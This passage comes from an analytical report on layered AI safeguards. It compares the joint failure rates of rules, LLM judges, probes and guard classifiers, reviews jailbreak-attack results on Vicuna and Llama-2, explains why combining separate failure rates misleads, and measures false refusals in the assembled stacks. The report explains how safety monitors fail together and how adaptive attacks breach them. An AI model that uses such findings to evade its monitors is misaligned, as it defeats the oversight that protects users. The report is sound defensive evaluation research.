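The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. The ratio is 1 if the misses are independent, and Yang required the whole interval around the estimate to lie between 0.5 and 2. Three of the four pairs had too few misses to pass the test even if the ratio had been exactly 1. For the rules and Sonnet, the interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35, which extends below the lower limit.

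Yang had also planned a looser test, which required a failure correlation within 0.30 of zero. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had written in the plan that the test would prove nothing if such a pair could pass it, and so discarded the result. Yang discloses having seen the results of an earlier set of verdicts before writing the plan.

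The table shows another reason for caution about the 1.3 per cent. It splits the result for the rules and Opus by collection, again counting referrals as catches. Opus's misses in each collection were calculated for this report from Yang's published correlations and joint misses.

| Collection | Dangerous actions | Missed by rules | Missed by Opus | Missed by both | Product predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
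| Internal | 129 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Independent | 344 | 21 | 47 | 6 | 2.9 |
| External | 87 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three pooled | 560 | 75 | 59 | 7 | 7.9 |

The rules did worst on the external collection, where Opus missed one action, and Opus did worst on the independent collection, where the rules did well. Pooling the collections therefore makes the two layers look more complementary than they are within any one collection. Applying the product rule within each collection and adding the results predicts 4.1 joint misses, but there were 7. On the independent collection alone, the rule predicts a joint miss rate of 0.8 per cent, and the actual rate is 1.7 per cent (author's own working).

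In Yang's own analysis, the odds ratio for the rules and Opus also rises, from 0.86 in the pooled data to 2.18 when inputs are compared only within collections, though chance could still explain the higher figure. Pooling cannot explain the strong dependence between Haiku and Opus, which have an odds ratio of about 15 in the pooled data and 13 within collections.

The rules also had an advantage on two of the collections, because their developers tuned them on the internal one and added rules when actions in the independent one exposed gaps. Yang later tested the layers on 558 risky code snippets from another team, and every layer missed most of them. On these snippets, the rules paired with a judge were slightly less than halfway from complete overlap in their misses to independence, and pairs of judges were between a tenth and a fifth of the way.

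So on a fixed set of inputs, the combined failure rate of a text-matching layer and a language model can be close to the product of their separate failure rates, but how close depends on the mix of inputs. None of these figures covers an attacker who knows the text-matching layer's patterns and writes an action that matches none of them.

### Why judges miss the same actions

Using judges from different companies didn't stop them from failing on the same inputs. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the collections. Its pairs with the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.43 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models. Its pair with the rules counted as about 1.8 layers.

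Language models that grade text show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar overlap among ten judges that could not be explained simply by model family, prompt style or training seed. The two papers estimate that their panels provided as much evidence as 2.2 and 3.5 independent votes, respectively. These figures are not comparable with Yang's layer counts, which describe how often every layer misses.

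Some actions may be hard for every judge, as in the difficulty models. To test this, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how Yang counted referrals. Yang concludes that the data don't determine how much difficulty explains, and that the remainder is not evidence that the judges share a flaw.

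The two judges seem unlikely to share a weakness to disguised commands. Actions that used encoding or other indirect wording got past both judges less often than plain actions of similar difficulty. However, this result is based on very few cases that both judges missed, and nobody had optimised the disguises against the judges.

### Correlation with no safeguard present

An adaptive attacker makes correlation harder to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of their 100 harmful goals the genetic search achieved against each layer. Two such records can match because the layers share a weakness, or because some goals are easy to achieve against any layer.

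If two layers block nothing, and the attack achieves 70 of the goals with probability 0.95 and the other 30 with probability 0.2, the layers' breach records will have a correlation of about 0.59 (author's own working). This correlation comes entirely from some goals being easier for the attack to achieve than others.

This is why Alotaibi and Ahmed compare each pair of layers with a baseline, the agreement between repeated runs of the attack on the unprotected model. The table shows their results on Vicuna.

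| Records compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same responses, graded twice | 0.93 on average |
| Two attack runs without any safeguard | 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66 (mean 0.62) |
| Two layers, neither of them the guard classifier | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| The guard classifier and another layer | 0.01 to 0.11 |

Five of the 15 pairs without the guard have a correlation above the baseline, which is the correlation the attack produces with no safeguards in place. The highest is 0.026 above it and belongs to the two probes, which were trained on the same examples. The three baseline measurements differ by up to 0.094, and the typical margin of error for a pair is several times wider than that. When human labels replace the automated ones where both exist, no pair exceeds the baseline.

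This result doesn't make it safe to subtract the baseline from a pair's correlation, get roughly zero and then multiply the failure rates. The search achieved 72 per cent of goals past the likelihood filter and 73 per cent past the middle-layer probe, and the correlation between them was 0.58. The two layers therefore both fail on about 64 per cent of goals, where the product rule predicts 53 per cent (author's own working). The baseline shows only that the experiment doesn't establish that this agreement comes from something the two layers have in common.

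The guard's low correlations are also easy to misread. The attack breached the guard on only 3 per cent of goals, so the guard's results hardly vary from goal to goal. Its correlation with the likelihood filter was 0.11, which is about the highest value possible when the attack breaches one layer on 3 per cent of goals and the other on 72 per cent. The attack therefore also breached the filter on nearly every goal where it breached the guard (author's own working).

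A reliable baseline needs more than one pair of runs. With two runs on Vicuna, the baseline was 0.66 and no pair of layers exceeded it. A third run lowered the baseline to 0.62, and five pairs then exceeded it. On Llama-2, where the attack rarely succeeds, the three baseline measurements were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the comparison cannot detect differences on that model.

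### How much the goals explain

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect of goal difficulty using the 15 pairs that exclude the guard. The average correlation among these pairs was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 when they held constant how often each goal succeeded against the unprotected model. Difficulty therefore accounted for 71 per cent of the association.

They also fitted a statistical model in which each goal has a hidden difficulty, each layer has a strength, and the layers otherwise fail independently. In this model, differences in difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.487, or 83 per cent of the observed value.

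Both estimates could be wrong, in opposite directions. Three runs against the unprotected model measure each goal's difficulty only roughly, so holding that measure constant probably removes too little of difficulty's effect. The fitted model also estimates difficulty from the attacks on the protected model. If several layers share a weakness on a particular goal, the fitted model may count that weakness as difficulty and overstate difficulty's effect (author's own working).

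The share of the association that difficulty accounts for also changes with the attack and the target. By the first method, it was 48 per cent under the attack that uses a language model to rewrite prompts and 34 per cent under the genetic search on Llama-2.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had instead expected the shared target model to explain the correlation. All seven layers protect that model, so a prompt that disrupts its refusals might also make several layers more likely to fail. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The pairing of harmful and harmless requests in the test set could also contribute, as could the use of one grader for every layer. To test their explanation, they propose changing the target model's safety training while leaving the layers unchanged. If the shared model is responsible, stronger safety training should lower the correlation.

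The reason two layers fail together affects what a developer should do about it, though not how often it happens on a given set of inputs. If the cause is goal difficulty, replacing one filter with another may achieve little, while training the model to refuse the easy goals could help against attacks on every layer.

### Eight hundred shared prompts

The correlations above compare goals, and each layer faced different prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every layer on the same 800 final prompts, which shows whether the layers fail on the same input. Without any safeguard, Vicuna gave a harmful response to 73.5 per cent of these prompts.

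| Layer | Prompts blocked | Vicuna's own response returned | Correlation with unprotected Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 793 | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 0.94 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Guard classifier | 786 | 14 | 0.07 |

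The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of 1 with each other because neither did anything on these prompts. For the same reason, each also has a correlation of 1 with having no safeguard. The correlation between them therefore doesn't show that two very different mechanisms have exactly the same blind spot. Four of the seven layers returned the model's own response to at least 770 of the 800 prompts.

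Multiplying these four layers' breach rates gives 28 per cent, but between 70 and 71 per cent of the prompts breach all four (author's own working). As with the unchanged requests, the product counts Vicuna's own refusals once per layer.

A low correlation between two layers isn't enough to justify multiplying their breach rates. The guard's breach rate was 1.4 per cent, and its correlation with the likelihood filter was only 0.07. Multiplying the two breach rates gives 1.0 per cent, but the filter blocked none of the prompts that got past the guard, so the true joint rate is 1.4 per cent (author's own working).

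For layers that do change the model's responses, the dependence is smaller but still present. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator had breach rates of 71 and 57 per cent. Their joint breach rate would be 41 per cent if the two layers failed independently, but the measured correlation implies about 50 per cent (author's own working). Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this part of the experiment on only one set of searches, so their results don't show how much these figures vary between runs.

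Block rates can mislead too. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its correlation with the unprotected model was still 0.97, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, which shows how many of the blocked prompts would have succeeded.

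### Dissimilar layers that both work

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, gives a more favourable example of a probe. The researchers trained a probe and separate classifier models on the same kind of data, then ran them all on the same red-teaming exchanges. The rank correlation was lower between the probe's scores and the small classifier's than between the scores of two classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also gave a lower attack success rate than combining the two classifiers.

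This agrees with Yang's finding that adding a different kind of mechanism helps more than adding another copy of the same one. This result doesn't give a joint failure rate, because the correlation covers scores on all exchanges, not just failures, and the combined system averages the two scores instead of letting either layer block an exchange. The probes on Vicuna also worked differently from the other layers, but they added almost no protection because they hardly ever blocked the attack's prompts.

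## Whether the assembled stack behaves as its parts predict

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several complete stacks and compared each breach rate with the intersection estimate, the share of goals on which every layer failed when attacked alone. On Vicuna, the stack of six layers without the guard classifier had a breach rate of 57.3 per cent, compared with an intersection estimate of 47.3 per cent. The strongest of the six layers, the perturbation aggregator, had a breach rate of 64.7 per cent on its own. Multiplying the six layers' separate breach rates gives 14 per cent, about a quarter of the measured rate (this report's calculation).

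### Six stacks on Vicuna

The table shows all six stacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked on Vicuna, with 300 attempts against each.

| Stack | Measured | Intersection estimate | Strongest layer alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, no guard classifier | 57% | 47% | 65% | 0.0018 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% | 0.0086 |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% | 0.0007 |
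| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% | 0.0005 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% | 0.0375 |
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0.69 |

The p-values come from an exact McNemar test comparing the measured rate with the estimate. The test uses only the attempts where the two disagree, and gives the probability that chance alone would split those attempts at least as unevenly. Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled their three runs into one test for each stack, because picking the smallest of three p-values would roughly triple the rate of false alarms.

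The intersection estimate was too low for all five stacks without the guard, by 6.7 to 10 percentage points, and it was too low in all three runs of each stack. The pooled test treats the 300 attempts as independent, but they cover only 100 goals, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small. The p-value of 0.0375 is therefore weak evidence on its own. The other four are smaller, so this error matters less for them.

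The seven-layer comparison can't show whether the stack does better or worse than estimated. The stack had 7 breaches in 300 attempts, the estimate predicted 5, and the two disagreed on only 6 attempts (author's own working). The guard stops so many of these attempts that any method of combining the figures would predict a breach rate close to zero.

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack outperformed its strongest layer by 7.4 points, less than half the 17.4 points that the intersection estimate predicted.

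### Chance in the separate searches

Chance in the genetic search is a simpler explanation for most of the gap. The intersection estimate counts a goal as protected if any one of the separate searches missed it, even if the layer being tested had nothing to do with the miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead attribute the gap to interactions between layers, which separate tests can't detect.

Two runs against the unprotected model show how large this effect is. Each run succeeded on about 74 per cent of goals, and the correlation between runs was 0.62 on average. By the two-layer identity, both runs succeed on

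0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

of the goals. Someone who treated these runs as tests of two layers would estimate a breach rate of 67 per cent for a stack with no safeguards in it, when the real rate is 74 per cent. This gap of 7 points is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs (author's own working).

Neither the likelihood filter nor the token-anomaly statistic blocked any of the prompts that the search optimised against it, so a stack of the two should behave almost exactly like the unprotected model. The stack did behave this way, with a breach rate of 72 per cent, but the intersection estimate was 65 per cent.

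The error grows with each added layer, because each additional search is another chance to miss a goal. If only the difficulty of the goals links the runs, six runs against the unprotected model would all succeed on 48 to 55 per cent of goals. The lower figure uses the spread of difficulty that Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted to their data, and the higher one uses a spread that reproduces the correlation of 0.62. The intersection estimate for the six-layer stack is 47 per cent, just below the range for six runs with no layers (author's own working).

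Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the correlations between layers with a baseline from repeated runs on the unprotected model, but they didn't compare the intersection estimate with such a baseline. That comparison would show how much of the estimated protection comes from luck in the attack search. Interactions between the layers may still contribute to the gap, but these attack results don't establish that.

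The practical warning is unaffected. A developer who calculated the intersection would still have expected more protection than the stack provided.

### The second target

On Llama-2, the six-layer stack had a breach rate of 6.3 per cent, nearly five times the intersection estimate of 1.3 per cent. The gap was 2, 6 and 7 percentage points in the three runs. The stack was breached on 17 attempts where the estimate predicted it would hold, and held on 2 where the estimate predicted a breach, which gives a p-value of 0.0007. If all three attempts at a goal always ended the same way, 17 against 2 would be equivalent to only about 6 against 1, and the p-value would be 0.125 (author's own working). The runs on this model agreed much less than that, so the appropriate p-value is probably closer to the published 0.0007.

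Luck in the attack's search matters even more here because the attack rarely succeeds. A run against unprotected Llama-2 succeeded on 14.7 per cent of goals, and the average correlation between runs was 0.30. Two such runs would both succeed on only about 6 per cent of goals (author's own working). Counting only those shared successes would therefore suggest that the risk had fallen by more than half, even though there were no protective layers.

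The refusal-priming prompt alone had a breach rate of 5.3 per cent on Llama-2, so the other five layers added no visible protection. No attempt breached the seven-layer stack, for which the intersection estimate was 0.3 per cent. The estimate and the measured result differed on one attempt, which again doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate.

### Why the first version found the opposite

In the first version of the experiment, Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked a six-layer stack on Vicuna without the guard. The intersection estimate was 19 per cent, but their search found no prompt that passed all six layers for any of the 100 goals. They therefore described the estimate's error as "conservative for the deployer". In the revision, Alotaibi and Ahmed instead call a composition estimate "a best case, not a projection". They don't explain the reversal, but the two texts describe several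 changes that could have caused it.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text used to set thresholds | The 100 prompts also used to measure false refusals | 805 instructions from another source |
| Runs of each search | 1 | 3 |
| Random choices in different searches | Shared | Independent |
| Breach rate of the token-anomaly statistic alone | 35% | 74% |
| Intersection estimate for six layers | 19% | 47% |
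| Measured breach rate for six layers | 0% | 57% |

Resetting the filters' thresholds changed the stack itself. In the first version, each filter with a threshold was allowed to block 1 per cent of 100 harmless prompts, so a single prompt determined the threshold. Alotaibi and colleagues later repeated the tests of single layers with thresholds set on the 805 outside instructions. The limit for the token-anomaly statistic rose from 0.27 to 0.52, and its breach rate rose from 35 to 64 per cent. The likelihood filter's limit rose from 4.85 to 6.52. Fluent attack prompts had averaged 4.47 in a small sample, only slightly below the old limit.

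The same change made both probes stricter. The middle-layer probe's threshold fell from 28.9 to −5.2, and the share of harmless prompts refused with that probe in place rose from 8 to 26 per cent. This didn't stop the attack, because in the revision all 300 attack prompts optimised against this probe scored −10.5 or lower. The new thresholds relaxed the two text filters, which had constrained the attack, and tightened two probes that it could evade.

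The revision also describes a stronger search, which starts from prompts that already work on the unprotected model and keeps learning from candidates that the layers block. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that discarding blocked candidates would make the search collapse early against a strict filter and understate what an attacker can reach. The attack settings listed in the first version include neither feature. In that version, the layers rejected every attempt before the model could answer, as would happen if the search had failed to get past several strict filters at once.

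A third change affects the estimate itself. In the first version, searches against different layers shared their random choices. If two layers blocked nothing and left the search's objective unchanged, the searches would be identical and reach the same goals, so their intersection would lose nothing to chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly made the searches independent, because the shared choices made the layers' failures look too similar. But independent searches miss different goals by chance, which shrinks the intersection and makes the estimate more optimistic (author's own working).

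Neither text reports results for the old stack under the new search or the new stack under the old search, so the effects of the thresholds and the search can't be separated. Grading probably didn't cause the original result of zero, since no prompt produced a response to grade.

The breaches in the revision are also stronger evidence than the zero in the first version. Each breach proves, barring grading errors, that an attacker can beat that stack on that goal, whereas the zero shows only that one search failed, and that version states that working prompts might still exist. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack aimed at a whole safeguard pipeline succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for conventional attacks.

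The revision has better evidence than the first version, with three runs, two targets and more stacks, but it still doesn't show that an intersection estimate is always too optimistic. Random misses in the separate searches make the estimate too low, while prompts that beat each layer separately but can't beat them together make it too high. Which error is larger depends on the layers and the search, so a developer can't correct the estimate by a fixed amount in one direction.

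### Layers that change what other layers receive

A layer that only admits or blocks prompts can't change another layer's verdict on a given prompt. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator, however, change what the target model receives. When both are present, the model receives altered copies of the user's prompt together with an added instruction, a combination it never received in the separate tests.

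Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the failure correlation between two layers from each layer's correlation with the unprotected model. On the 800 shared prompts, this worked best when one of the layers did almost nothing. On Vicuna, 18 of the 21 pairs contain at most one layer that acts substantially on the prompt or response, and the prediction was within 0.04 for those pairs. It was too high by 0.015 to 0.055 for the other three, in which both layers act. On Llama-2, where more of the layers act, it was off by 0.155 on average for six pairs in which both layers act, and by as much as 0.222.

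A layer's effect can also reverse when the model behind it changes. On Vicuna, the aggregator lowered the breach rate from 76 to 54 per cent on attack prompts developed against the unprotected model. On the corresponding Llama-2 prompts, the rate was 15 per cent without the aggregator and 17 per cent with it. When the attack search targeted the aggregator on Llama-2, it succeeded on 50 per cent of goals.

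Most of that 50 per cent comes from better prompts, since the prompts from one of these searches also breached unprotected Llama-2 42 per cent of the time. The aggregator raised the rate on those prompts to 53 per cent, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The aggregator relies on altered attack prompts making the model refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the alterations could instead weaken the model's refusals, so that most of the altered copies produce a harmful answer and the majority vote returns one of them. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate it.

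Researchers had studied such conflicts before, mostly in classifiers and between defences against different risks. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, describe two ways a later defence can defeat an earlier one. It may overwrite the earlier defence's changes or remove a weakness that the earlier defence depends on. For example, an owner can mark a model by training it to give a secret response to certain unusual inputs. Later training the model to resist manipulated inputs can suppress that response and so erase the mark.

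Knowing the stage at which each defence acts isn't enough to predict how defences will behave together. Duddu and colleagues tested a common rule of thumb, that defences are compatible if they act at different stages (such as before, during and after training), on 30 combinations that nobody had examined before. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 36 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their own method, which checks for the two causes of conflict, reached 86 per cent, but it predicts whether a combination works, not how often the combined defences fail.

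Layers can also break each other through ordinary software faults. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, combined four defences for an AI agent that stores notes from conversations and retrieves them later. One defence, the reranker, uses a language model to assess whether each retrieved note is trustworthy and drops those that it rates untrustworthy. In the combined system, each defence wrapped around the next, so the reranker lost direct access to the stored notes and failed on every question.

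The failure caused a visible crash, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. Without a crash, the failure could have looked like a valid result. In an earlier version of the same code, a defence treated text as safe if its calls to the language model kept failing. If the reranker had handled its error that way, it would have admitted every note while its good results from separate testing still counted towards the stack (author's own working). Bhowmik now stops a run when a call fails, and checks that each defence returns exactly one verdict for each item it should judge. A developer can run this check on harmless traffic.

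### False refusals

The strongest evidence that the layers interact comes from harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a harmless prompt as falsely refused if a layer blocked it or the model declined to answer. The table gives the results on Vicuna for both sets of harmless prompts.

| | 100 matched prompts | 400 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 8% | 16% |
| Guard classifier alone | 26% | 35% |
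| Refusal-priming prompt alone | 39% | 86% |
| Refused with at least one of the seven layers, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if the layers refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled seven-layer stack | 83% | 99.5% |

If the layers only blocked prompts, the stack would refuse exactly the prompts that at least one layer refuses, which is 60 of the 100 in the matched set. The assembled stack refused all 60, as well as 23 of the other 40, which Vicuna had answered when each layer was tested alone (author's own working).

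These 23 refusals probably come from combining the refusal-priming prompt with the aggregator. Search luck can't explain them, because the harmless prompts are fixed and nobody optimises them. The model may answer when the request is slightly garbled or when an instruction encourages refusal, but refuse when both are true. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results don't confirm this, because none of the four pairs they attacked contains both layers. The effect doesn't require the guard, since the six-layer stack refused 82 per cent of the matched prompts, compared with the 56 per cent predicted from the separate tests.

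Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes contribute by reading activations that the other two layers have already altered. This conflicts with their description of the stack, in which the probes read the raw prompt before either of those layers acts.

The independence formula gave a refusal rate of 81 per cent, close to the measured 83, because two effects it ignores nearly cancel. The layers tend to refuse the same harmless prompts, which lowers the expected rate from 81 to 60 per cent, and interactions between the layers then add 23 points. These effects may not cancel in another stack.

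The first version of the experiment found the same pattern. The separate tests predicted that the stack would refuse 52 per cent of the matched prompts, and it refused 81 per cent. The finding on attacks reversed when the thresholds changed, but this one held, so it is the more dependable of the two, at least for this stack on Vicuna. The Llama-2 results can't confirm it, because the unprotected model already refused half of the matched prompts and the stack refused all of them, as the separate tests had predicted.

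A false-refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests a developer tests. The middle-layer probe, set to block about 1 per cent of ordinary instructions, blocked 26 per cent of the matched prompts, which are harmless but resemble the harmful ones. Combining one safeguard's rate on ordinary instructions with another's rate on sensitive but harmless questions would therefore be the same mistake as combining figures from different attacks.

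Stacking defences doesn't always multiply their overhead. Bhowmik's study tested anomaly detection, in which a language model screens each message before the agent stores anything from it. This increased the agent's use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 1.5 per cent. The reranker increased it by 3.0 per cent, and all four defences together by 4.5 per cent. The full stack was exactly as accurate as anomaly detection alone in every conversation. But the defences that screen messages blocked only three messages per run, so they had few opportunities to affect the reranker. Bhowmik used no attacks and warns that filters that block more often may interact.

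On Vicuna, combining the guard with six other layers added very little protection against the genetic search and caused many more refusals of harmless prompts. The guard alone had a breach rate of 3.0 per cent and refused 26 per cent of the matched harmless prompts, while the full seven-layer stack had a breach rate of 2.3 per cent and refused 83 per cent. Without the guard, the stack refused 82 per cent of the harmless prompts, yet the attack obtained harmful answers in 57 per cent of attempts. The other six layers might be more useful against the attacker language model, which got past the guard alone in 19 per cent of attempts, but the stack results come from the genetic search and don't show how much more.
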